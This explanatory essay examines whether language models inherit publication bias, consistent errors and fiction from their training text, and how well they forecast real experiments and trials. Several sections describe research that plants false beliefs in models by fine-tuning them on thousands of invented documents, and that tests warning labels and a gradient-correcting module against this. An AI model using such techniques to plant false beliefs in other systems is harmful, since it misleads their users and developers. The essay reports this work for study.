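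In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether records of failed reactions would help a language model predict outcomes. They started with a model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients, trained on about 400,000 reactions from US patents, nearly all of them successful. They then trained it further on one family of reactions, in which a halogen atom such as bromine attaches to a ring of carbon atoms. A reaction counted as a failure if the atom attached in the wrong place.

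One version of the model learned only from successful reactions, through ordinary fine-tuning. The other used reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate program to tell successes from failures, and the model received a reward when its prediction looked like a success. The table shows how often each version predicted the right product for successful reactions that it had not seen:

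| Successes available | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with 748 failures as well |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning didn't improve the original model, while reinforcement learning with the failures added nearly four percentage points. But another 198 successes added almost 14 points, and with those, ordinary fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. Failures seem to partly substitute for successes when successes are scarce.

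This is weaker support for publishing failures than it first appears. The researchers created the 748 failures by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position on paper, so no chemist had run those reactions. With real results from automated experiments, and few successes to learn from, the gain was about three points on the tuning data (64.4% against 61.0%) and about one point on the final test. The two versions differed in training method as well as data. The researchers measured accuracy only on reactions that succeed, so the experiment can't show whether the failures made the model less likely to predict success for reactions that fail.

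Automated laboratories may be a better source, because a robot can run every combination on a list and record each result. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* trained models on such data, with up to 100,000 reactions of one type. Of the reactions the models picked as promising, 87% worked, compared with about 61% of those picked by chemists with PhD-level training. The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the recorded failures.

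Some failures are much more informative than others. Lee proposes sorting them into three types:

- Type A is a failure of method, such as a study with too few participants or the wrong statistical test.
- Type B is a sound experiment that found no effect.
- Type C is a failure where nobody can tell whether the method or the idea was at fault.

In the earlier arithmetic on study size, a failure to show a benefit among 180 people is only 1.3 times as likely if the treatment is useless as if it has a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, so it is very weak evidence that the treatment is useless. Among 1,600 people, such a failure is nearly 50 times as likely if the treatment is useless. A model that treated both failures as proof that the treatment doesn't work would go from overestimating treatments' effects to underestimating them.

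Lee warns that large numbers of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, and calls the classification preliminary and untested. In the proposed test, models would predict the outcomes of several hundred finished clinical trials after reading about related trials. Some models would read only about successes, some only about failures and some about both, with or without an analysis of why each failure happened. Lee expects that reading only about successes will make predictions worse than reading nothing, and that the analyzed failures will help most.

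### Learning from a model's own trials

A system that acts for itself can learn the outcomes of its actions without waiting for anyone to publish them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the consequences. David Silver led much of the work on systems that taught themselves to play Go, and he has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company trains systems without any human data.

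They argue from history that a system inherits the errors of the people it learns from. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 1,000 years ago might have explained them by God. People moved beyond these ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. They say a system that can't do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is. They also object to training in which people judge an answer before anyone has tried it, because a judge who believes in a useless remedy will reward the model for recommending it. They prefer grounded rewards, their term for measurements of what happened, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate.

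Mathematics suits this approach very well. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The program checks every attempt, so the system's record of its own work includes the failures.

Reporting can again be selective when the outcomes come from people. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from its users' reports of pain. Suppose 30 of 100 users improve after following its advice, and 90% of those who improve keep using the assistant but only 45% of the others do. It will then receive reports of 27 improvements and 31 or 32 failures, so the apparent success rate will be about 46% rather than 30%. Unlike a reader of reviews, the assistant has a record of everyone it advised, so it can identify the 41 or 42 people who didn't report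 back and try to contact them.

Complete records wouldn't be enough to identify causes either. If an assistant recommended a herb only on a user's worst days, the user would usually feel better afterward even if the herb did nothing, because of regression to the mean. The assistant would wrongly credit the herb unless it sometimes withheld the recommendation at random and compared the outcomes. Such experiments would need patients' consent and probably an ethics committee's approval.

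Real-world experiments would also take time. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an AI system can't complete a drug trial overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI progress. A coding system can test thousands of programs in an afternoon, but finding out whether a diet prevents heart attacks takes years. For outcomes this slow, models will have to rely on records made by people for a long time.

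### Whether other texts already contain the answer

Supporters of the second view can fairly reply that the missing information must come from outside the biased reports but can still be in the training text. Pretraining data can include trial registries, failed replications, regulators' files and a large literature on publication bias. Lee's own paper quotes the figures for unwritten null results in the TESS program and for registered reports in psychology, so training data that includes it contains some of the reporting rates a model needs.

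A language model could use publication rates as Bareinboim and colleagues allow. In TESS, supportive results were three times as likely as null ones to be published. If 90% of the published experiments on a similar question are supportive, the odds of a supportive result among them are 9 to 1. Dividing by three gives odds of 3 to 1 among all experiments, or a success rate of 75%. This calculation requires no new experiments and no access to unpublished results.

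Chemists have also tried to correct their literature without collecting failures. *Positivity is All You Need (PAYN)* (2025) uses a technique that learns from known successes and examples whose outcome is unknown. Such techniques generally need an assumption about which successes get labelled, so how well they work can depend on how well chemists understand that selection.

The reply is weakest for reports whose filter nobody has measured. De Barra and colleagues could estimate the ratios for diet books and fertility pills only because clinical researchers had followed comparable people. No such study exists for most herbs, business strategies and parenting tips. A model might reasonably guess that the ratio for the back pain remedy is between the two that de Barra and colleagues' data imply, 1.8 and 35. With 81% positive reports, the true recovery rate would then be between 11% and 70%,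 a range that includes both the useless remedy and the effective one.

Knowing the ratio doesn't help if people never report failures. Every report is positive whatever the true rate, and there are no failure reports to count more heavily. A recovery rate is also of little use without the rate among untreated people. Medical textbooks often describe how common illnesses develop untreated, so a model may be able to supply that rate for back pain. It is much less likely to learn how often shy children become confident without any of the methods that parents recommend online.

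Even a correction that is accurate on average can't identify which treatments fail. Suppose two drugs each have three published trials, all positive and equally convincing, but the first drug's maker is hiding three failed trials and the second's is hiding none. A model that corrects for how often companies hide failures should lower its estimate for both drugs by the same amount. Its estimates could be perfectly calibrated across hundreds of drugs and still give a doctor no reason to choose one of these two over the other. A registry that listed six trials for the first drug and three for the second would provide a reason, even if the results of the three hidden trials were never posted.

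## Does training filter out consistent errors and labelled fiction?

Even without a registry, training might remove some errors. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that learns by finding patterns might pick up the right answer and treat the wrong ones as noise.

All three views imply much the same result when errors are random. Suppose that 500 texts give the correct date of a battle and another 500 give wrong dates scattered over a century. The correct date is by far the most common date, so even a model that only copies frequencies will give it when asked for its best guess.

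The views disagree about systematic errors. If all 500 mistaken texts give the same wrong date, the inheritance view predicts that the model will assign it the same probability as the correct one. On the second view, the model may detect clues about which texts are reliable. On the third, there are no such clues when the whole record is biased in the same direction. Publication bias, folk medicine and television resuscitations all produce systematic errors, so a process that removed only inconsistent errors would leave them in place.

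### Learning from right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text indicated which was correct.

In one version the mistakes were random, so a solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*.

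A model can pass the obvious test, giving the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, without favoring the truth. Suppose it only copies the frequencies in its training text, where 50% of the answers are correct and the other 50% are divided equally among nine wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 5.6%, so the correct answer is more probable than any of them and has 50/(50 + 5.6), or about 90%, of each pair's combined probability.

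Krestnikov therefore counted every wrong answer that the random or consistent errors could have produced:

share = P(correct answer) / (P(correct answer) + total P of all possible wrong answers).

A model that copies frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

On this measure, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors. Comparing the correct answer only with the wrong one in the training text would have given 77.6%, making the model's preference for the truth look three times as large relative to a baseline of 50%. Smaller models scored below 50%, but this doesn't show that they preferred errors, because they were bad at arithmetic and a model that can't work out the correct answer can't give it much probability.

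When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities because there is less to predict. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models treated the false rule and the true one almost equally.

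The results were similar for a second collection, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution:

| Parameters | Share for the correct answer, random errors | Share for the correct answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A preference of nine percentage points is modest, but random errors do little harm even without it. When the largest of these models wrote their own solutions, they got 52.8% of problems right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed a consistent rule. A model with no preference for the truth would also do better after training with random errors, because the probability of error would be split among different wrong answers.

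Even with four randomly wrong solutions to every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. Consistent errors had a much stronger effect. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of problems when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This is close to what the inheritance view predicts.

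### Errors that vary but follow a pattern

Folk beliefs are often less uniform than a single false rule. For example, the old doctrine that a herb treats the body part it resembles gives a different false answer for each herb, but anyone who knows the doctrine can predict all of these answers.

Krestnikov tested something similar with larger models. The wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus an amount from a fixed table of ten. In one version, the last digit of one of the numbers determined which amount to add, so a model could learn to predict the error. Other versions made the choice harder to predict:

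| How the wrong answer was chosen | Share for the correct answer, 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a sum of all the numbers, which the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By two digits | 49.2% | n/a |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The correct answer did best when the models couldn't predict which error would appear. It fell below 50% when they could predict the error from one digit, although this may only mean that the models were less sure of their arithmetic. Between the correct answer and the wrong answer that the table produced, the smaller model still gave the correct answer 65% of the probability.

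These results don't show why predictable errors survive. The paper's title comes from the idea that training compresses text. One true rule covers every problem, while a model has to memorize random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression doesn't favor the truth. If compression were the whole explanation, models should favor the true rule more strongly as the false rule gets longer.

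Krestnikov argued for this in the first version of the paper, in March 2026, but withdrew the claim after measuring it properly. The test used false rules that relied on between 1 and 64 stored numbers. These are the results for the 86-million-parameter models:

| Stored numbers in the false rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share against the wrong answer in the training text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
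| Share against all possible wrong answers | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The apparent trend toward the truth in the first row arises only because longer rules made it harder to guess which wrong answer would appear. Counting all the wrong answers removes the trend. Compression could still have some effect, but the experiments don't measure it.

The first column also contains an exception, the rule with one stored number. This rule was perfectly consistent, yet models of every size gave the correct answer more often, between 55.6% and 63.0% of the time. Nobody knows what distinguishes this rule from the others, so it would be wrong to conclude that training never filters out a consistent error.

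A consistent error may also be easier to reject if it conflicts with other results. When Krestnikov added tasks that checked results against another area of mathematics, the smallest models preferred the correct answer in 71% of problems, up from 47%. The largest models tested improved less, from 51% to about 61%. These figures come from the simpler pairwise comparison, but they suggest that checking a rule against other calculations helps models reject it if it is false. A failed replication, if published, could do the same for a false published finding.

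Real pretraining has more checks of this kind. A false claim about a drug may conflict with what textbooks say about the liver, while these models were trained only on the problems and their solutions. Their training data also didn't show who wrote each solution, so they couldn't learn to discount an unreliable source. Both differences would help a real model. But the true rule appeared in half of the solutions in the main experiments, and the failures of a useless herb usually get far less coverage than that.

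The models were also small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design barely preferred the truth to random errors (51.2%), so even that preference may depend on the design. One test did use ordinary prose, taking Wikipedia paragraphs and swapping names according to a fixed list. The models preferred the altered paragraphs slightly more often than the originals, so they didn't favour the truth over these consistent errors either.

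### Warning labels on false documents

Novels should be easier to correct for than biased research, because publishers label them as fiction. If a model used that label during training, it could learn what happens in a story without treating the events as real.

*Believe It or Not* taught a model false claims through thousands of invented documents and tested putting warnings on them. One warning stated that the text was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer one identified the false parts, and another called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan".

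The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model easily identified the warnings when the researchers showed it the same documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, but it could still learn the claims when it was trained on those documents.

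Changing the apparent source didn't help either. The model believed the claims about equally whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. In the experiment where models learned to distrust a random tag, they had already seen which tag went with false definitions. Here nothing in the training showed that documents with one kind of source were less accurate.

One approach that did work was to train the model on conversations with an instruction saying that certain claims were false but that the model had to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claims. They think the training affected the model's role-playing but not its ordinary answers. Another possible reason is that a model told to pretend is already likely to give the false answers, so training has little left to change. The same instruction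 worked less well when placed at the top of documents.

### Changing the update instead of the text

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested stronger labels on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each document appeared between emphatic statements that its claims were entirely untrue. One set of about 10,000 documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Other sets described an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists and a mixed group of 50 invented things.

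After fine-tuning on the labelled documents, the models identified the claims as fictional in only about 9% of their answers. The table shows how often they rejected the claims in each test:

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unlabelled documents, with a module that edits the training | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
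| Unlabelled documents, plus answers that call the claims fictional | 95% | 100% | n/a | n/a |

The labels made no clear difference. There was an apparent drop for the dentist, but the 30% has a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

However, the 9% probably exaggerates how much the models believed. Penman counted an answer as accepting the claim if it added details consistent with the story, such as opening hours for the dentist. By that standard, someone who gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street without mentioning that he is fictional would count as believing he is real. The criticism applies less to the Sheeran documents, which make a false claim about a real person and a real race.

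The module in the third row works on the gradient, which is the training procedure's calculation of how to change each parameter so that a text becomes more probable. The module adds a correction before the change takes effect:

gradient used = ordinary gradient + correction.

Penman first trained the module to produce the right corrections, using documents about roughly 4,000 subjects. For each subject, one copy of the model answered questions after a prompt told it that the claims were fictional. Penman then adjusted the module until another copy, trained through it on unlabelled documents, gave similar answers without the prompt. The finished module worked on new subjects, and the model did about as well as before on two general tests of knowledge.

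With the module, models called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. This figure appears to average two versions of the module. The version in the table, which treats the documents simply as fiction, averages 88%. Another version, which averages 95%, teaches the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, planted the documents as a test.

The module can't recognize fiction, so developers have to choose which documents to pass through it. They could do this for a library of novels, but not for fake reviews they haven't identified. In this respect the method fits the third view, because the crucial information comes from outside the text. Penman tested it on only one fairly small model and trained only a small set of added parameters, so it may not work for full pretraining.

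### How models know that Hogwarts is fictional

If models absorbed novels the way they absorb these documents, they should believe that Hogwarts is real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested this on the same model, Qwen3-8B, in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They asked the model whether something was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and measured the probability of each word coming next. The score is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart.

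The unmodified model scored 0.992 on famous fiction. On average, it gave real things such as Eton College a 99.4% probability of being real, and fictional ones such as Hogwarts and the Death Star 0.2%. It also scored 0.938 on names invented for the test, such as a mineral called "orrenite". Its training data can't have labelled orrenite as fictional, so it probably classifies unfamiliar names as invented. That shortcut wouldn't work for Hogwarts, which appears in many texts.

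Fine-tuning on a single false claim damaged this ability. Sutradhar and Roger tested 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents that confidently asserted one such claim. The models' average score fell to 0.925 for famous fiction and 0.620 for invented names. They rated the invented things as 34% likely to be real, up from less than 1%. Training on a narrow set of documents can therefore make a model more likely to rate unrelated invented things as real, which is a reason for caution when using such experiments to predict the effects of pretraining.

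The study didn't test why the original model does so well. The most plausible explanation is that pretraining includes many texts about novels as well as the novels. Reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles discuss Hogwarts as J. K. Rowling's invention, and lists of British schools leave it out. A model that treated Hogwarts as a real school would predict these texts badly, so training would correct the error.

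Narrow fine-tuning provides little correction of this kind. Suppose 1,000 documents carry a warning and all say that Sheeran won the 100 meters. A model can learn that Sheeran won, or only that documents with this warning say so. Both predict the 1,000 documents equally well, so training on them doesn't favor the second. Penman mixed in ordinary web text for the Sheeran test, but few of those pages would have mentioned who won the race.

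The last row of Penman's results supports this explanation. When the training included answers that discussed the claims as fictional, the model rejected those claims at least 95% of the time, even though the documents had no labels. These answers work much like reviews of a novel. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training answers also resembled the ones that the final test was designed to detect.

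Penman suggests that the labels may fail because they are so much shorter than the documents. This could contribute, but in *Believe It or Not* a much longer warning that listed the false parts still didn't work for plausible claims. The style of the documents may matter more. They resembled news articles, textbooks and online discussions, so everything except the warning read like factual writing, whereas a romance novel reads like fiction on every page. These experiments are therefore a better guide to how models treat false reports with a disclaimer than to how they treat novels.

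Later training could also explain some of the difference, since Qwen3-8B had already learned to answer users' questions before anyone tested it on Hogwarts. None of these studies ran a more direct experiment, which would train models on the same invented novel, with and without reviews of it, and then ask them about its characters and its general claims.

The general claims are the harder problem for anyone learning about cause and effect. Reviewers of a novel usually make clear that the heroine is invented, but rarely mention that the herb that cured her doesn't work. A model could similarly classify every patient in *Grey's Anatomy* as fictional and still draw its predictions about CPR from the series, as human viewers may do. For CPR, the model can at least be trained on medical studies that compare television with real hospitals, but most plot conventions probably haven't been studied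 this way.

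## Do models expect too much of real experiments?

Researchers can also look for inherited errors in finished models by having them predict the results of real experiments. A model that has inherited publication bias should overestimate how often treatments work and how large their effects are.

Whether a model appears to expect too much depends on which experiments it is tested against. In the earlier example, 180-person studies of a treatment with a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations averaged 0.385 when journals published only the significant ones. A model that had learned from those journals would predict about 0.385 for the next study. It would look accurate against other published studies, because their results are inflated too. The error would show up only against a set of studies that kept every result, significant or not.

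For this reason, a model's success at predicting published results reveals little about publication bias. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an OpenAI model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. The model had to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But if few of the published conclusions were null, a model would lose little accuracy by never predicting a null result. The test also covered only the direction of each effect, so it couldn't show whether the model overestimated the size of effects.

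### Predictions twice the size of the real effects

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a better test in *Nature* in 2026. They assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the message one group in the experiment had read, and the survey question, and it predicted the respondent's answer. They then compared the simulated answers across groups, as they would with real ones, instead of asking GPT-4 how large each effect would be. If simulated respondents who read a message rated a policy at 60 out of 100 and the others rated it at 54, the predicted effect would be six points.

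The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for studies that hadn't been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from that data. But the predicted effects were too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were around twice the size of the real ones.

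Predictions can correlate well with real effects and still be badly inflated, because correlation ignores scale. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is twice the real effect. A campaign that used these predictions to pick the best message would choose correctly.

A researcher who used a model's inflated prediction to plan an experiment would recruit too few people. If the model predicts an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, about 200 participants should give an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 0.20, the chance is only about 29%, and the researcher would need nearly 800 people to reach 80%. The 200-person study would probably get a null result and go unpublished. If it did reach significance, it would overestimate the effect, and a later model might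 learn from that estimate.

The researchers also tried 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments for the same problem. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Treatments that experts have designed for the same purpose may have similar effects, which would make them harder to rank. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes.

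### The literature or the simulated respondents

Publication bias could explain this twofold exaggeration. The corrections by Bartoš and colleagues imply that typical published effects are too large by a factor of about 1.4 in psychology and nearly three in economics.

But simulating respondents could also exaggerate effects even if the model had learned from a balanced literature. Real participants skim. If a message moves careful readers by 10 points and half the participants don't really read it, the average effect is 5 points. A simulated participant always has the message in its prompt, so the simulation might give 10. Simulated answers may also vary less than real ones, which would inflate effects measured in standard deviations. If the spread is half as wide, the same difference between groups counts as an effect twice as large.

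Three comparisons could help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | If the literature is responsible | If the simulation is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated effects against published ones | About the same size | Simulated effects larger |
| Simulation against a direct question about the effect | Both too large | Direct answer closer to the truth |
| Fields with strong and weak publication filters | Larger errors where the filter is stronger | Similar errors in both |

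Some evidence on the first comparison points to the simulation as the source of the exaggeration. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychological experiments from leading journals. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but most of its effects were larger than the upper end of the original study's confidence interval. If GPT-4 had only learned inflated effects from journals, its effects should have roughly matched the published ones.

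GPT-4 also produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. This result is harder to interpret, because researchers can cheaply simulate many participants, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant.

There is less evidence on the second comparison. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts of the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Since correlation ignores scale, these figures don't show whether GPT-4's forecasts were too large.

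In one case a model clearly predicted effects that were too small. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different versions to different readers and counted the clicks. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each version, and the effects calculated from its predictions were only 39% as large as the real ones. A literature that exaggerates effects should have pushed the predictions the other way. Perhaps the model gave similar headlines nearly the same number because it had no good way to judge which words would attract clicks.

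The size of the error also depends on the model. *LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on a math reasoning task and a social judgment task. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. As with the exaggerated summaries, the scientific papers alone can't easily explain why different companies' models differ.

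The third comparison would be the most direct test of whether publication bias is the cause. Lee suggests measuring the share of published results that are positive and the share of registered trials that succeed in each of several medical fields. If models' errors were larger in fields with a wider gap between the two shares, that would be good evidence that the models had inherited the bias. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers asked each model for direct forecasts, because the errors could not then come from simulating respondents.

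### Does later training make models optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism without any real outcomes. They wrote 60 scenarios and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the matching bad one. The two answers should add up to 100. The score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

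and Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average score is positive. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two exceptions were both from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

However, the score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. Removing the brackets gives P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two outcomes identically. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a pessimistic model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A positive score shows only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, perhaps because the model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average success and failure estimates with 50, which could help separate the two cases, but they base their count of 14 optimists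 and two pessimists on the combined score.

The results on later training are more useful. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. The score fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four from the Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. Some pretrained models, including two of the four Llama models, often failed to give a usable answer, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. But pretraining texts alone can't explain why a model's probabilities change so much after pretraining. If a chatbot overestimates how well a new drug will work, later training may be partly responsible, along with the medical journals in its pretraining texts.

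### Too little belief in true hypotheses

Some recent models have made the opposite mistake from the one that inheritance predicts. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses for which the data contained a direct test. A typical hypothesis was that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. Others were that cancer cells depend on a gene to survive, or that a genetic variant affects a human trait. The model read up to 16 related results, but not the result of the direct test, and then gave the probability that the hypothesis was true.

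Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, they would assign the true one a higher probability about 75% and 74% of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low. The researchers measured overall accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

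A forecaster can rank hypotheses perfectly and still get a score of 0.25. Suppose a model gives every true hypothesis a 30% chance and every false one 10%. Its squared errors are 0.7² = 0.49 on the true ones and 0.1² = 0.01 on the false ones, which average 0.25.

In the Cochrane test, by contrast, models too often predicted a benefit from useless treatments. Lower probabilities may have been reasonable for the biology hypotheses, though. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, whereas a drug picked at random probably has little effect on a gene picked at random. A model that started from a realistic rate would give probabilities that were too low for this artificial mix. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their rankings, so the artificial mix may be only part of the problem.

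Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on hypotheses whose answers they knew. One version received a reward of

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

for each forecast. If hypotheses of some kind are true 30% of the time, the average reward is highest when the model says 30%, so exaggerating in either direction costs it something. Unlike pretraining, this rewards the model for predicting what happened. The most accurate version, trained with a similar penalty, had a Brier score of 0.177, and it ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time.

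To see whether the improvement carried over to a new field, the researchers trained the model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. This makes sense, because learning which genes respond to a drug is little help in predicting which variants affect height, while a tendency to give probabilities that are too low could be the same in every field.

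In each of the three fields, however, half of the hypotheses were true. The model may have learned to center its probabilities on 50%, which would look like good calibration in any field with the same mix. If only a tenth of the hypotheses in a new field were true, its probabilities could be far too high. Testing the model on fields with different proportions of true hypotheses would show whether it had learned something more general.

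A model that could discount unreliable evidence should also be able to identify which of its own predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions came from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

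The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they judged highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how they rated an outcome's predictability or their own confidence. A laboratory could therefore save money by skipping experiments that experts found predictable, but it couldn't rely on the models' judgments in the same way.

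The test included models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. It also drew only on published papers, so it can't show whether the models expected too many successes. The results suggest that the models had trouble choosing relevant knowledge. Background information selected by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, while information the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

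### Clinical trials that the models remember

Lee proposed a test on finished clinical trials that fits the question more closely. In its simplest form, models would be given only what was known at the start of each trial and would estimate how likely it was to succeed. Lee expects them to overestimate the failed trials' chances, but the proposal includes no results.

Even an ideal forecaster would seem to do badly on that measure. Suppose 100 trials each have a 40% chance of success, and a forecaster says 40% every time. About 60 of the trials will fail, all of which the forecaster gave a 40% chance. A fairer test would compare the average forecast for all the trials, 40%, with the share that succeeded.

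Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a similar test and found two ways it can go wrong. Four models estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion instead of stopping early. The registry's description of each trial included the number of patients, which was a strong clue to the outcome even though it looks like part of the plan. Once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the number who actually enrolled. The typical completed trial had enrolled 102% of its planned number, and the typical stopped trial only 47%.

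The models also remembered many of the trials. Fezzi removed the title, the registry number and the enrollment figure, and asked the models to identify each trial from the rest of its design. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, and the other models did so for 43% to 63%. When the models saw only a trial's registry number and title, they predicted its outcome about as well as from the full description without the enrollment figure.

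The table shows how often each model would give a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Full record | Without enrollment | Trials whose status became final after November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 72% | 57% |

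The last column covers 136 other trials, again without enrollment figures, whose outcomes came too late to be in GPT-5.5's training data. The scores for Gemini and DeepSeek were too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

The later trials may have been harder to predict, so lost memory of outcomes may not explain the whole drop. Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. If memory were Claude's main advantage over GPT-5.5, its lead should have been largest on those 93. It led by only one percentage point on them, but by 24 points on the 43 trials whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data. But only nine of those 43 trials had stopped early, so the larger lead may be partly luck.

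Every model underestimated how many of the original 675 trials would finish. The average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. This adds little to the evidence against inherited optimism, because a completed trial can still show that a drug is useless. A model could therefore correctly predict that a trial will finish and still greatly overestimate the drug's benefit. Trials also stop for many reasons besides a failing drug. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full collection, lack of benefit was the stated reason for only 16%, and trouble recruiting patients for 28%.

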